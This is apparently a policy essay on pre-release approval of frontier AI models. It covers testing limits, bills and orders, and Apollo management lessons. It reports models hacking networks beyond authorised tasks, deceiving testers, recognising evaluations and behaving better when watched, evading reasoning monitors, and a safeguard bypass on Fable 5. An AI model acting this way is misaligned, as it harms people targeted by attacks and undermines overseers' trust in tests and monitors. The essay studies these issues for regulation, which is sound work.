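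OpenAI has held a model back on evidence of this sort. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A regulator could have refused GPT-6.1 Astra on the same grounds, but would have found it much harder to say what GPT-6.2 Astra's better results proved.

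### When a model recognises the test

Testers want to know how a model will behave outside the test. If it behaves well because it has recognised the test, they learn only how it behaves when tested. This is less of a problem in drug trials, because a drug cannot detect that it is in a trial. Patients' expectations can still affect how they feel, which is why the comparison group takes a placebo.

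AISI (2026) replayed the July scenario with several models and found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. AISI says it cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they had recognised an evaluation. Both explanations predict the same test results, so repeating the test would not show which is correct.

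A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic looked for this in its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the transcripts the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

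The more tests a model recognises, the further its measured failure rate can fall below the true rate. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests, never misbehaves in those, and behaves in the rest as it would in real use. Testers then measure a failure rate of (1 − *r*) times the true rate. If *r* is 43 percent, they measure a little over half the true rate, and a regulator could allow for that error. If *r* is 99.9 percent, a model that fails once in 100 real uses appears to fail once in 100,000, and a regulator could not correct for that without knowing *r*.

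A model that thinks it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. A developer could use this finding to explain away almost any bad result. The researchers recommend against accepting that excuse, and the July incident supports them because the people targeted were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* also notes that, during ordinary use, some models say they are in a simulation.

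An approval agency should count bad behaviour in a test heavily against a model, even if the model identified the situation as a simulation. It should give good behaviour less weight, unless the developer can show that the model behaves the same way when it does not identify the situation as a possible test.

### Evidence other than trials

The most developed alternative is the safety case. A developer starts with a claim, such as "nobody can use this service to break into a power company", and splits it into smaller, testable claims. The release conditions in *Certified Safe* work similarly. Two of the five major difficulties the plan lists are writing a list of conditions that is both specific and complete, and finding a reliable experiment for each condition.

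Testing a model and its monitor separately can take far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose the model attempts a harmful action no more than once in 1,000 uses, and the monitor misses no more than one such action in 100. If the two failures are independent, harm gets through at most once in 100,000 uses. Testers could support the first figure with about 3,000 trials of the model and the second with about 300 staged attacks on the monitor. Testing the whole system would take 300,000 trials. But if the model misbehaves mainly in ways the monitor is bad at catching, the true rate could be close to one in 1,000. A safety case for AI would therefore need evidence that the layers of protection do not fail together.

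Safety cases can also become paperwork that fails to identify hazards. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, although the aircraft had a recent safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard. An AI developer that writes its own safety case has an even stronger motive to assume its system is safe, so a regulator would need reviewers whose job is to look for what the safety case missed.

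Examining a model's internals could eventually reveal what testing its behaviour cannot. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 already use such tools to detect when the model recognises a test without saying so. If researchers could also suppress that recognition and repeat the test, they could measure how much it affects the model's behaviour. For now these methods give clues but not proof, because nobody can show that they find every dangerous tendency. Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes there and can sometimes evade monitors, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

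A staged release could supply the large number of uses that trials lack. A service with a million uses a day passes 3 million in three days, and these are real uses instead of an evaluator's guess at them. They provide evidence about failures only if the developer notices the failures. AISI had no purpose-built live monitoring for its July test, and discovered the problem because general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. One of Anthropic's four incidents dated from January 2026, and the company did not find it until August. In a staged release, real people also bear the first failures, which is acceptable for acne cream or tax advice but not for help with a virus.

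Incident reports take even less effort, and one company's report can lead others to look for the same fault. OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found its first three cases. It found the fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Incident reports are a good reason to withdraw an approval, but they are weak evidence for granting one. They count failures but not uses, so a regulator cannot calculate a failure rate from them, and a year with few reports may mean only that nobody looked for incidents.

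### Dangerous abilities before misalignment

Some people who accept all this still think approval could begin soon for dangerous abilities, especially hacking. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes this case. Tests of hacking are fairly objective, because a model either exploits a flaw in a piece of software or doesn't. The essay argues that tests for help with biological weapons or for encouraging self-harm are more open to dispute. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI told the National Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The essay argues that this benchmark could support a mandatory review, although the order ruled one out.

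The results from Zero Energy fit this argument. Twelve runs settled what GPT-6.2 Astra could do to that network, and nobody had to interpret its motives. Misalignment is harder to judge, even after an incident. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of models going rogue can hide the human decisions behind an incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, considered the same incidents extremely serious because the models had repeatedly chosen routes that nobody had authorised. Experts rarely disagree about whether a hacker got into a network, but two of them could watch the same test for misalignment and disagree about whether the model had failed it.

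A capability test can justify restricting a model more easily than it can justify approving one. When a model fails to break into a system, it may lack the ability, or it may have had poor tools or testers who gave up too early. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI could say only that its early tests of Astra did not rule out the "Critical" level for hacking. A model might also hold back in a test, so the measure of its ability would depend on its alignment too.

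This matters less for weak models. If a model fails every task by a wide margin, despite skilled testers and good tools, a regulator can reasonably conclude that it is too weak to do much damage. But that argument fails for the most capable models, which an approval agency would mainly exist to judge. Once a model breaks into a hardened network every time, its developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold against determined users and that the model won't attack on its own. AISI switched the safeguards off for Zero Energy, so its twelve runs are no evidence that safeguards would hold, and the July test suggests it would be hard to show that a model won't attack on its own.

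## Who can stop a model, on what proof, and how it is enforced

Tests will often leave real doubt about whether a frontier model is safe, so the law has to specify who bears the burden of proof. A developer that has to prove its model is safe cannot release it while that doubt remains, but it can if the government has to prove the model is dangerous.

### Four ways to assign the burden of proof

Under approval regulation, a developer must prove that its model is safe before releasing it. Under a looser system, the developer notifies a regulator and may release the model unless the regulator objects within a set time. Alternatively, the government could have to persuade a judge before it can stop a release. Testing could also be voluntary, so that the developer may let the government examine the model but still decides whether to release it.

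American drug law has used three of these designs in turn: court orders after 1906, objection after 1938 and approval since 1962.

Suppose a company has a model that can break into well-defended networks when its safeguards are off. Testers turn the safeguards on, try 300 times to make the model attack, and fail every time. That still leaves room for a failure rate of nearly 1 in 100. The government's experts put the chance that releasing the model would soon lead to a catastrophe at 20 percent, and the company accepts their figure. The rules in this table are as invented as the model:

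| Design | Rule | Outcome at 20 percent | Outcome if nobody had tested the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The developer must show that the risk is below 5 percent | Held back until there is better evidence | Held back |
| Objection | The regulator has 60 days to show that the risk is above 10 percent | Held back, if the regulator finishes in time | Released after 60 days |
| Court order | The government must show that a catastrophe is more likely than not | Released | Released |
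| Voluntary testing | The developer decides | Released if the developer accepts the risk | Released if the developer accepts the risk |

Only an approval requirement is certain to block the release of an untested model, which gives the developer a strong reason to test. If the government must instead go to court to stop a model, the developer has a reason not to test, because a good result gains it nothing and a bad one could help the government's case. A law that relies on the courts therefore needs a separate duty to test.

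The standard of proof can matter as much as who has to meet it. If the judge could stop any release that carried a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the court system would block this model too.

### From "just like an FDA drug" to voluntary testing

Kevin Hassett's comparison with drugs in May 2026 implied the strictest of these designs, but his full remark was tentative. He said the administration was "studying possibly an executive order" to give companies a clear road map (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back against the idea, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

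President Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, Lawfare reports. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it". The draft had never contained an FDA-style approval scheme, though Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, treated the cancellation as the end of that idea. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the May draft and the final version ruled out mandatory licensing.

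The main change cut the time the government would have with a model from up to 90 days to up to 30. The Washington Times (2026) reported industry worries that the longer period could delay products or stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. It named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as reported opponents of the draft, and OpenAI as a reported supporter.

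Trump signed the final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. The director of the National Security Agency uses the classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

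Even without a veto, the government and the developer can use the 30 days to give the model to chosen operators of critical infrastructure, who can then find and repair their weaknesses before attackers get it. But a developer that dislikes the government's findings can release the model anyway, and one that expects bad findings does not have to take part. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Sacks praised its ban on licensing, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

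### How export law stopped two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took two models off the market through export controls instead. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 so that it would find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department then imposed the controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

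*What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* (The News International, 2026) reports that access to a Claude model stopped on June 12 and resumed on July 1, the day after the government lifted export controls. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute was therefore right that the controls had taken the model offline for weeks, although the government had not directly ordered a full shutdown.

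Export law is poorly suited to this purpose because it sorts users by nationality rather than by what they do. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a bill partly in response. His announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), said the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, saw the episode as "picking winners and losers", according to Simple News Channel's *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026).

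The episode also makes the June order less voluntary than it looks, because a company that refuses to share a model now knows that the government has another way to stop the model and that nobody has published the standard for using that power.

### The bills in Congress

Two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

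The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a government-licensed auditor to judge whether the plan is good enough. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists fines of up to $1 million a day and court injunctions against companies that break these rules. It lists no power to block a model for being dangerous, so a company that followed every procedure could apparently release a model that its auditor thought unsafe.

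Obernolte's next bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), kept the auditors and added an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model would have to do this in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

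The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger was too urgent to allow it. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A provisional order would last 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at the time.

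A company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. In practice, the judge would mainly ask whether the Secretary had considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly from it. Before a final order, the courts could hear only constitutional claims.

The government therefore bears the burden of proof, as in a court system, but it can act before a judge has ruled. Proving "imminent catastrophic risk" is also easier than the phrase suggests, because the bill requires a present or impending *risk* of catastrophe, not an impending catastrophe. A 20 percent chance, as in the invented example, could well be enough.

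The bill's main weakness as a check on new models is that a company may release a model on the same day it publishes the safety report, so Commerce could learn of a danger at the same time as the public. Auditors might warn the department sooner, since the largest developers would need an assessment at least every six months. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

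Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, co-sponsored by the Republican Nathaniel Moran, concerns models that have already gone wrong. The largest developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it in an emergency, such as a loss of control. A company without a working switch would face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order would face up to $20 million a day. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but voters answering such a question do not have to weigh the costs. A switch on the developer's servers also would not stop copies of a model running elsewhere.

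In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced another bill, which would set up a framework for testing frontier models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

A group of senators discussed a broader power. Their draft, as reported in Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026), would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could then challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were also debating whether to let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Such a demand would move part of the burden of proof to the developer and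 bring the Senate draft closer to drug regulation than either House bill.

Nobody had published the text of the Senate bill when Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described the talks in mid-September, and without a text it is impossible to say how close the bill comes to FDA-style approval. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee could not take up a bill before the November elections. One second-hand report, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, attributes the delay to disagreements with Anthropic, which objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

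### Anthropic's proposals

On June 10, two days before it lost access to its own models, Anthropic published a proposal to require independent safety tests and let the government block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research.

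The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October was narrower. It defined catastrophe in nearly the same way as the FRONTIER Act, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. But the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model, and no other department or official could suspend one. The News International quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill matched the company's framework. The bill and the framework may be consistent, but it matters a lot whether the government must win in court before it acts or can act first and defend its decision later. If a dangerous model's weights were about to become public, even a week in court could be too long.

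In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a wider plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply without anyone having to prove anything. Amodei opposes a general pause.

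One estimate suggests that short delays may achieve little. When Amodei published the plan, he announced that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), calculated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work will continue during the delay.

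If the same proportion held, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone those capabilities by about three to six days. A legal requirement would probably delay them longer, because it would also bind the other American developers and would apply when a new model begins to speed up research. The forecast also leaves out what the developer might learn during the wait. Three months of testing could reveal a fault even if it hardly delayed the next dangerous model.

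### The White House Accord

The administration has so far chosen agreements with companies over new law. On September 29 Trump and six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president said at the signing that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

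The government and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31 each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. Companies must therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that a company would face no penalty for missing a deadline.

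None of the proposals for a mandatory system had become law by early December 2026. The latest record found for the FRONTIER Act, a September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), showed the bill waiting in a House committee.

| Proposal | Closest design | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hassett's remark | Approval | Dropped; the June order ruled out licensing |
| June executive order | Voluntary testing | In force |
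| Great American AI Act | Mandatory audits without a veto | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Objection at any time, with the burden on the government | Introduced in July, not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency shutdown after release | Introduced in July, not law |
| Senate draft | Objection, with a challenge in court | No published text in September; talks then stalled |
| Anthropic's draft | Court order | Circulated in Congress in October |
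| Amodei's plan | Waiting period, with a veto over training | Published in November |
| White House Accord | Voluntary audits | Signed; first deadline December 31 |

### Arguments about a veto

Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use regulation for their own benefit. This usually happens through fixed costs. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, that would take 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but a fifth of the budget of one that spends $100 million.

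The House bill, the FRONTIER Act, partly addresses this objection. Its yearly compliance audits would apply only to developers that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The stricter assessments would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Smaller frontier developers would still have to publish safety reports and obey emergency orders, but the leading developers would bear most of the expense.

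Capture could also happen when the standard is drafted. A company that drafts its own law, as Anthropic did, can set the threshold for government action so high that it will rarely apply. But companies disagree about what suits them. The heads of two large AI developers were reportedly among the opponents of even a voluntary 90-day review in May.

Critics also fear that officials would use a veto to punish companies they dislike, and the bill gives them some grounds. The Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can fire at will, would have to consult a more specialised official but could overrule them. A provisional order could keep a model offline for 45 days, roughly a tenth or more of many models' useful lives, before any court examined the evidence.

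The Secretary would, however, have to give reasons and notify Congress within three days, and could not repeat a provisional order on the same facts. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. After the events of June, a company worried about arbitrary power might be safer with this law.

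Supporters of a mandatory system reply that voluntary testing leaves the final decision with the developer. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They also asked Congress to let states go further than federal law. Both House proposals would restrict states' power to do so.

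OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the need for a veto, since the company gave up a planned release without being ordered to. However, OpenAI had set the standard that the model failed and could have changed it. Voluntary testing is most likely to break down when a company is losing ground to rivals and its model only just fails, which is also when a veto would be most useful.

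### Finding the training run and controlling the weights

A regulator can't rule on a model without knowing that it exists. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much hardware. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips that each average 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With their cooling, these chips might draw 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. Only a few companies make such chips, and only a few can house that many, so a government could require chip makers and data centres to report large customers.

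The FRONTIER Act places no reporting duty on chip makers or cloud companies and relies on large developers to register themselves. The fine for operating without registration is $10,000 a day, or less than $4 million a year, for companies that have by definition spent at least $1 billion on AI.

Even a good reporting system would have gaps. Companies use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers, so an inspector at a busy data centre could not tell which was happening without access to its records. A developer might also split a training run between several sites. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is another weakness, because officials can raise it from 10²⁶ operations but cannot lower it as training becomes more efficient.

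A veto is much weaker once the weights have left the developer. Under the bill, a developer must report theft of weights within 72 hours as a critical safety incident, but no order to the developer will retrieve weights that have been stolen or published. An emergency order would cover fine-tuned versions of a model and newer models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. Checks before training and before publication would therefore be more effective than any later order.

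Foreign developers are a harder problem for an AI regulator than for the FDA, which can inspect foreign factories and have shipments stopped at the border. The FRONTIER Act covers companies that operate in foreign commerce, so it probably reaches a Chinese developer with American customers. An American cloud company that knew of an order against a model and kept hosting it would probably also be breaking the law. But several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run on a private machine.

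A veto over American models would still give defenders time to prepare. If foreign developers took six months to publish an equally capable model, defenders would have six months to repair the weaknesses it could exploit. The veto would achieve more if other governments adopted similar rules, and less if customers moved to untested foreign models.

Fines work only if they are large compared with what a company gains by disobeying. Breaking an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could cost up to $10 million a day. A company with $5 billion of revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so it could not afford to ignore the order for long. A company with $50 billion of revenue a year takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine with about 7 percent of that. Its executives would probably care more about the possible prison sentence of up to ten years for deliberate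 violations.

### Staff and access

The natural place for an American AI regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. In 2024 Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, at most $10 million. By comparison, the FDA has a budget of about $7 billion a year and employed more than 18,000 people before job cuts in 2025. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had around 3,500 staff in 2024, many of them examiners, and spent over $1 billion.

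The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from developers and auditors. The $100 million is about a seventieth of the FDA's budget, but CAISI would have far fewer companies to oversee. It works out to nearly $17 million a year for each of the six signatories of the White House Accord. The bank regulator spends an average of a little over $1 million on each of the roughly 1,000 institutions it supervises, though much more on the largest.

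CAISI could run out of money for tests before money for staff. If each run cost as much as one of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the British test network, the 3 million runs needed to rule out a one-in-a-million success rate would use up five years of the agency's proposed budget. CAISI would also compete for staff with the companies it regulates. The draft would let it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale, but probably not enough to match the companies' offers.

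Bank supervision is a better model than drug approval for giving officials access to a company. FDA reviewers mostly judge a dossier about a finished product, while the largest American banks have long had teams of examiners who work with them all year and can look at their records as they change. Amodei's similar proposal to put evaluators inside AI companies would let officials see how the companies use their models internally, which no application for release would fully describe. But access does not ensure that problems get fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them.

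The House proposals would leave much of the checking to private auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed auditor could see a developer's unredacted records and systems and interview its staff. The developer would choose the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The main safeguard is the government's power to revoke the auditor's licence if a model it had passed turned out to be unacceptably risky. Injured people could rarely sue an auditor, because the bill protects auditors from liability except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

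Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors, and the largest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire an auditor. If both used all their time, the first auditor would start about 18 months after the bill became law, which is longer than many models remain in use.

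## How the Apollo programme turned money into a result

An approval agency can refuse a model that fails its tests, but someone else has to work out how to build one that passes. Apollo is an attractive precedent for a government that wants to fund that work, because it met its deadline. Other large research budgets have produced much less, so how NASA spent the money matters.

### A goal that anyone could check

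On April 12, 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Eight days later, President Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson in his *Memorandum for Vice President* whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, a Moon landing or any other programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win".

Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, replied that the Soviets already had a rocket able to launch a space laboratory. Neither country could yet send people around the Moon or land them on it, but with a strong effort the United States might do both first, by 1966 or 1967. Johnson also listed weather, communications and navigation satellites, in which the United States was already ahead. Kennedy chose the landing, which was more dramatic and far enough in the future for the Americans to catch up.

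Anyone with a television could tell whether NASA had met the goal of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home alive by the end of the decade. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) lists four other official goals, including "preeminence in space" and scientific exploration of the Moon. Nobody could have said exactly when the country achieved preeminence, and in practice the landing took priority. Lambright, in *Managing America to the Moon*, notes that scientists disliked this priority but at least understood it. NASA did not send a professional geologist to the Moon until its last landing, in December 1972.

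The goal was also within reach. NASA had been studying lunar landings since 1959 and knew of no scientific obstacle. *The Science of Moonshots* (Mohsin, 2026) contrasts Apollo with the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the whole human brain on a computer. That project also had a clear goal, but scientists objected from the start that the technology did not exist. It ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, without producing the simulation. But a programme can sometimes begin without its main tool. The Human Genome Project started when nobody could read DNA fast enough, so it first paid for better methods.

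### Money and people

The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts Apollo's cost at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. NASA's total of $19.4 billion appears to leave out most of the spending on buildings, salaries and overhead. The $309 billion figure is based on an index for aerospace projects, whose costs have risen faster than most prices. Adjusting for general inflation would give a figure nearer $200 billion.

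Apollo's average annual spending was less than half its peak. The familiar figure of 0.4 percent of GDP describes only 1966, the most expensive year, when the programme cost $3.0 billion, or 2.2 percent of federal spending. Based on NASA's total for the programme, spending averaged $1.4 billion a year over 14 budget years. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), a paper about when a crash programme for AGI might succeed, converts the peak share of GDP into an annual budget of about $80 billion. A programme with that peak and Apollo's pattern of spending would average about $37 billion a year, and over 14 years it would cost roughly $600 billion less than one that spent $80 billion every year. Another common figure, 5.3 percent of the federal budget, covers everything NASA did in 1965, not just Apollo.

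Apollo's spending peaked three years before the first landing, while engineers were still developing the rocket and spacecraft, and fell as they moved on to building and flying them. The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, argues that later NASA programmes mostly missed their schedules because they lacked this early funding.

James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, also allowed for the possibility that Congress would give him less money than he asked for, as it did later in the decade. NASA first estimated that Apollo would cost about $20 billion. Webb stretched the estimates as far as he could so that he could still finish with less (American Spacecraft, *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*). But he would not spend more whenever the schedule slipped. In 1962 the head of human spaceflight, Brainerd Holmes, wanted extra money to catch up. Webb refused because he thought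 Congress would trust NASA only if its budget requests were credible. Kennedy backed him, and Holmes soon left.

At its height the programme employed about 400,000 people. NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, and nearly everyone else worked for contractors and universities. Webb often said that 90 to 95 percent of Apollo spending went outside the government. Aerospace companies already had many of the people and factories that NASA needed, and the contracts also won political support. NASA put its new centre for human spaceflight near Houston, the home of the congressman who chaired the subcommittee responsible for its budget.

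### Dividing up the work

When Kennedy announced the goal, NASA had not decided how to reach the Moon. It could send one enormous rocket straight there, assemble a spacecraft in Earth orbit, or put a spacecraft into orbit around the Moon and send a small lander down from it. The enormous rocket would have taken too long to develop. The third plan, lunar orbit rendezvous, saved the most weight because the fuel and heat shield for the journey home could stay in orbit. Kennedy's science adviser thought it too risky, but Kennedy again supported Webb, and NASA formally told the president of its choice in December 1962. Engineers then knew they were building two craft, a command module to carry the crew home and a lunar module to land.

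Apollo's engineers kept the connections between the parts as simple as possible. Low explains in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that only about 100 wires joined the spacecraft to its rocket, so one person could understand them all and work out how a change on one side would affect the other. With ten times as many wires, he thought, the job might have needed a hundred or even a thousand times as many people. Only 36 wires connected the two spacecraft. NASA also wrote documents that defined everything that crossed each boundary, so a company that followed them could work on its own part without constantly consulting the others.

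Levin and Maas use the term "surface area" for how easily a problem splits into parts that many teams can solve at once. Apollo had a large surface area once NASA had chosen its route, which is why it could use so many people.

Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman missile, ran a central programme office with authority over design, testing and purchasing. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* describes how managers treated cost, schedule and reliability as linked. Kennedy had fixed the date and wanted the crew back alive, so cost was the main thing managers could let rise. NASA paid for many backups. For example, the spacecraft carried three fuel cells, any one of which could supply enough power for the return from the Moon.

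Phillips also set strict rules for design changes. His manual of May 1964 followed Air Force procedures, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. George Low, who took over the spacecraft office in 1967, assumed that any change cancels the value of earlier tests. A regulator faces the same difficulty with updates to an AI model. Low's control board met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969, approving 1,341 changes and rejecting 356. The rejection rate was low because reviewers had already removed most proposals that safety did not require. The board examined a small piece of plastic for an astronaut's ballpoint pen in as much technical detail as a new hatch.

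NASA needed engineers who could tell whether a contractor had done its work properly. When North American Aviation delivered faulty second stages for the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, rocket designer Wernher von Braun's team took every stage apart and inspected each piece. Production nearly stopped. James Webb, NASA's administrator, told the team that they had to trust American industry, and an engineer showed him a rag they had found inside a stage. They agreed that NASA would spend 10 percent of its funding on keeping its own expertise and checking the contractors.

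### Testing the parts and then the whole rocket

Low considered testing the most important reason for the spacecraft's reliability. Engineers dropped the command module into water 52 times and onto land 48 times. They also shook, heated and cooled components that were otherwise ready to install. About 5 percent failed the vibration test and 10 percent the temperature test. Low thought that if those components had failed in flight, NASA would probably still have been waiting for its first landing.

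Von Braun's team wanted to build up to the complete rocket over several launches, adding and testing one stage at a time. George Mueller, who had succeeded Holmes, decided to fly all the stages together on the first launch to save time. The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967, without a crew. The decision did save time, and Lambright counts it as a risk that paid off. But the second flight had major failures caused by defects that the first had not revealed. NASA found these defects before it put people on board because it had planned a second flight without a crew.

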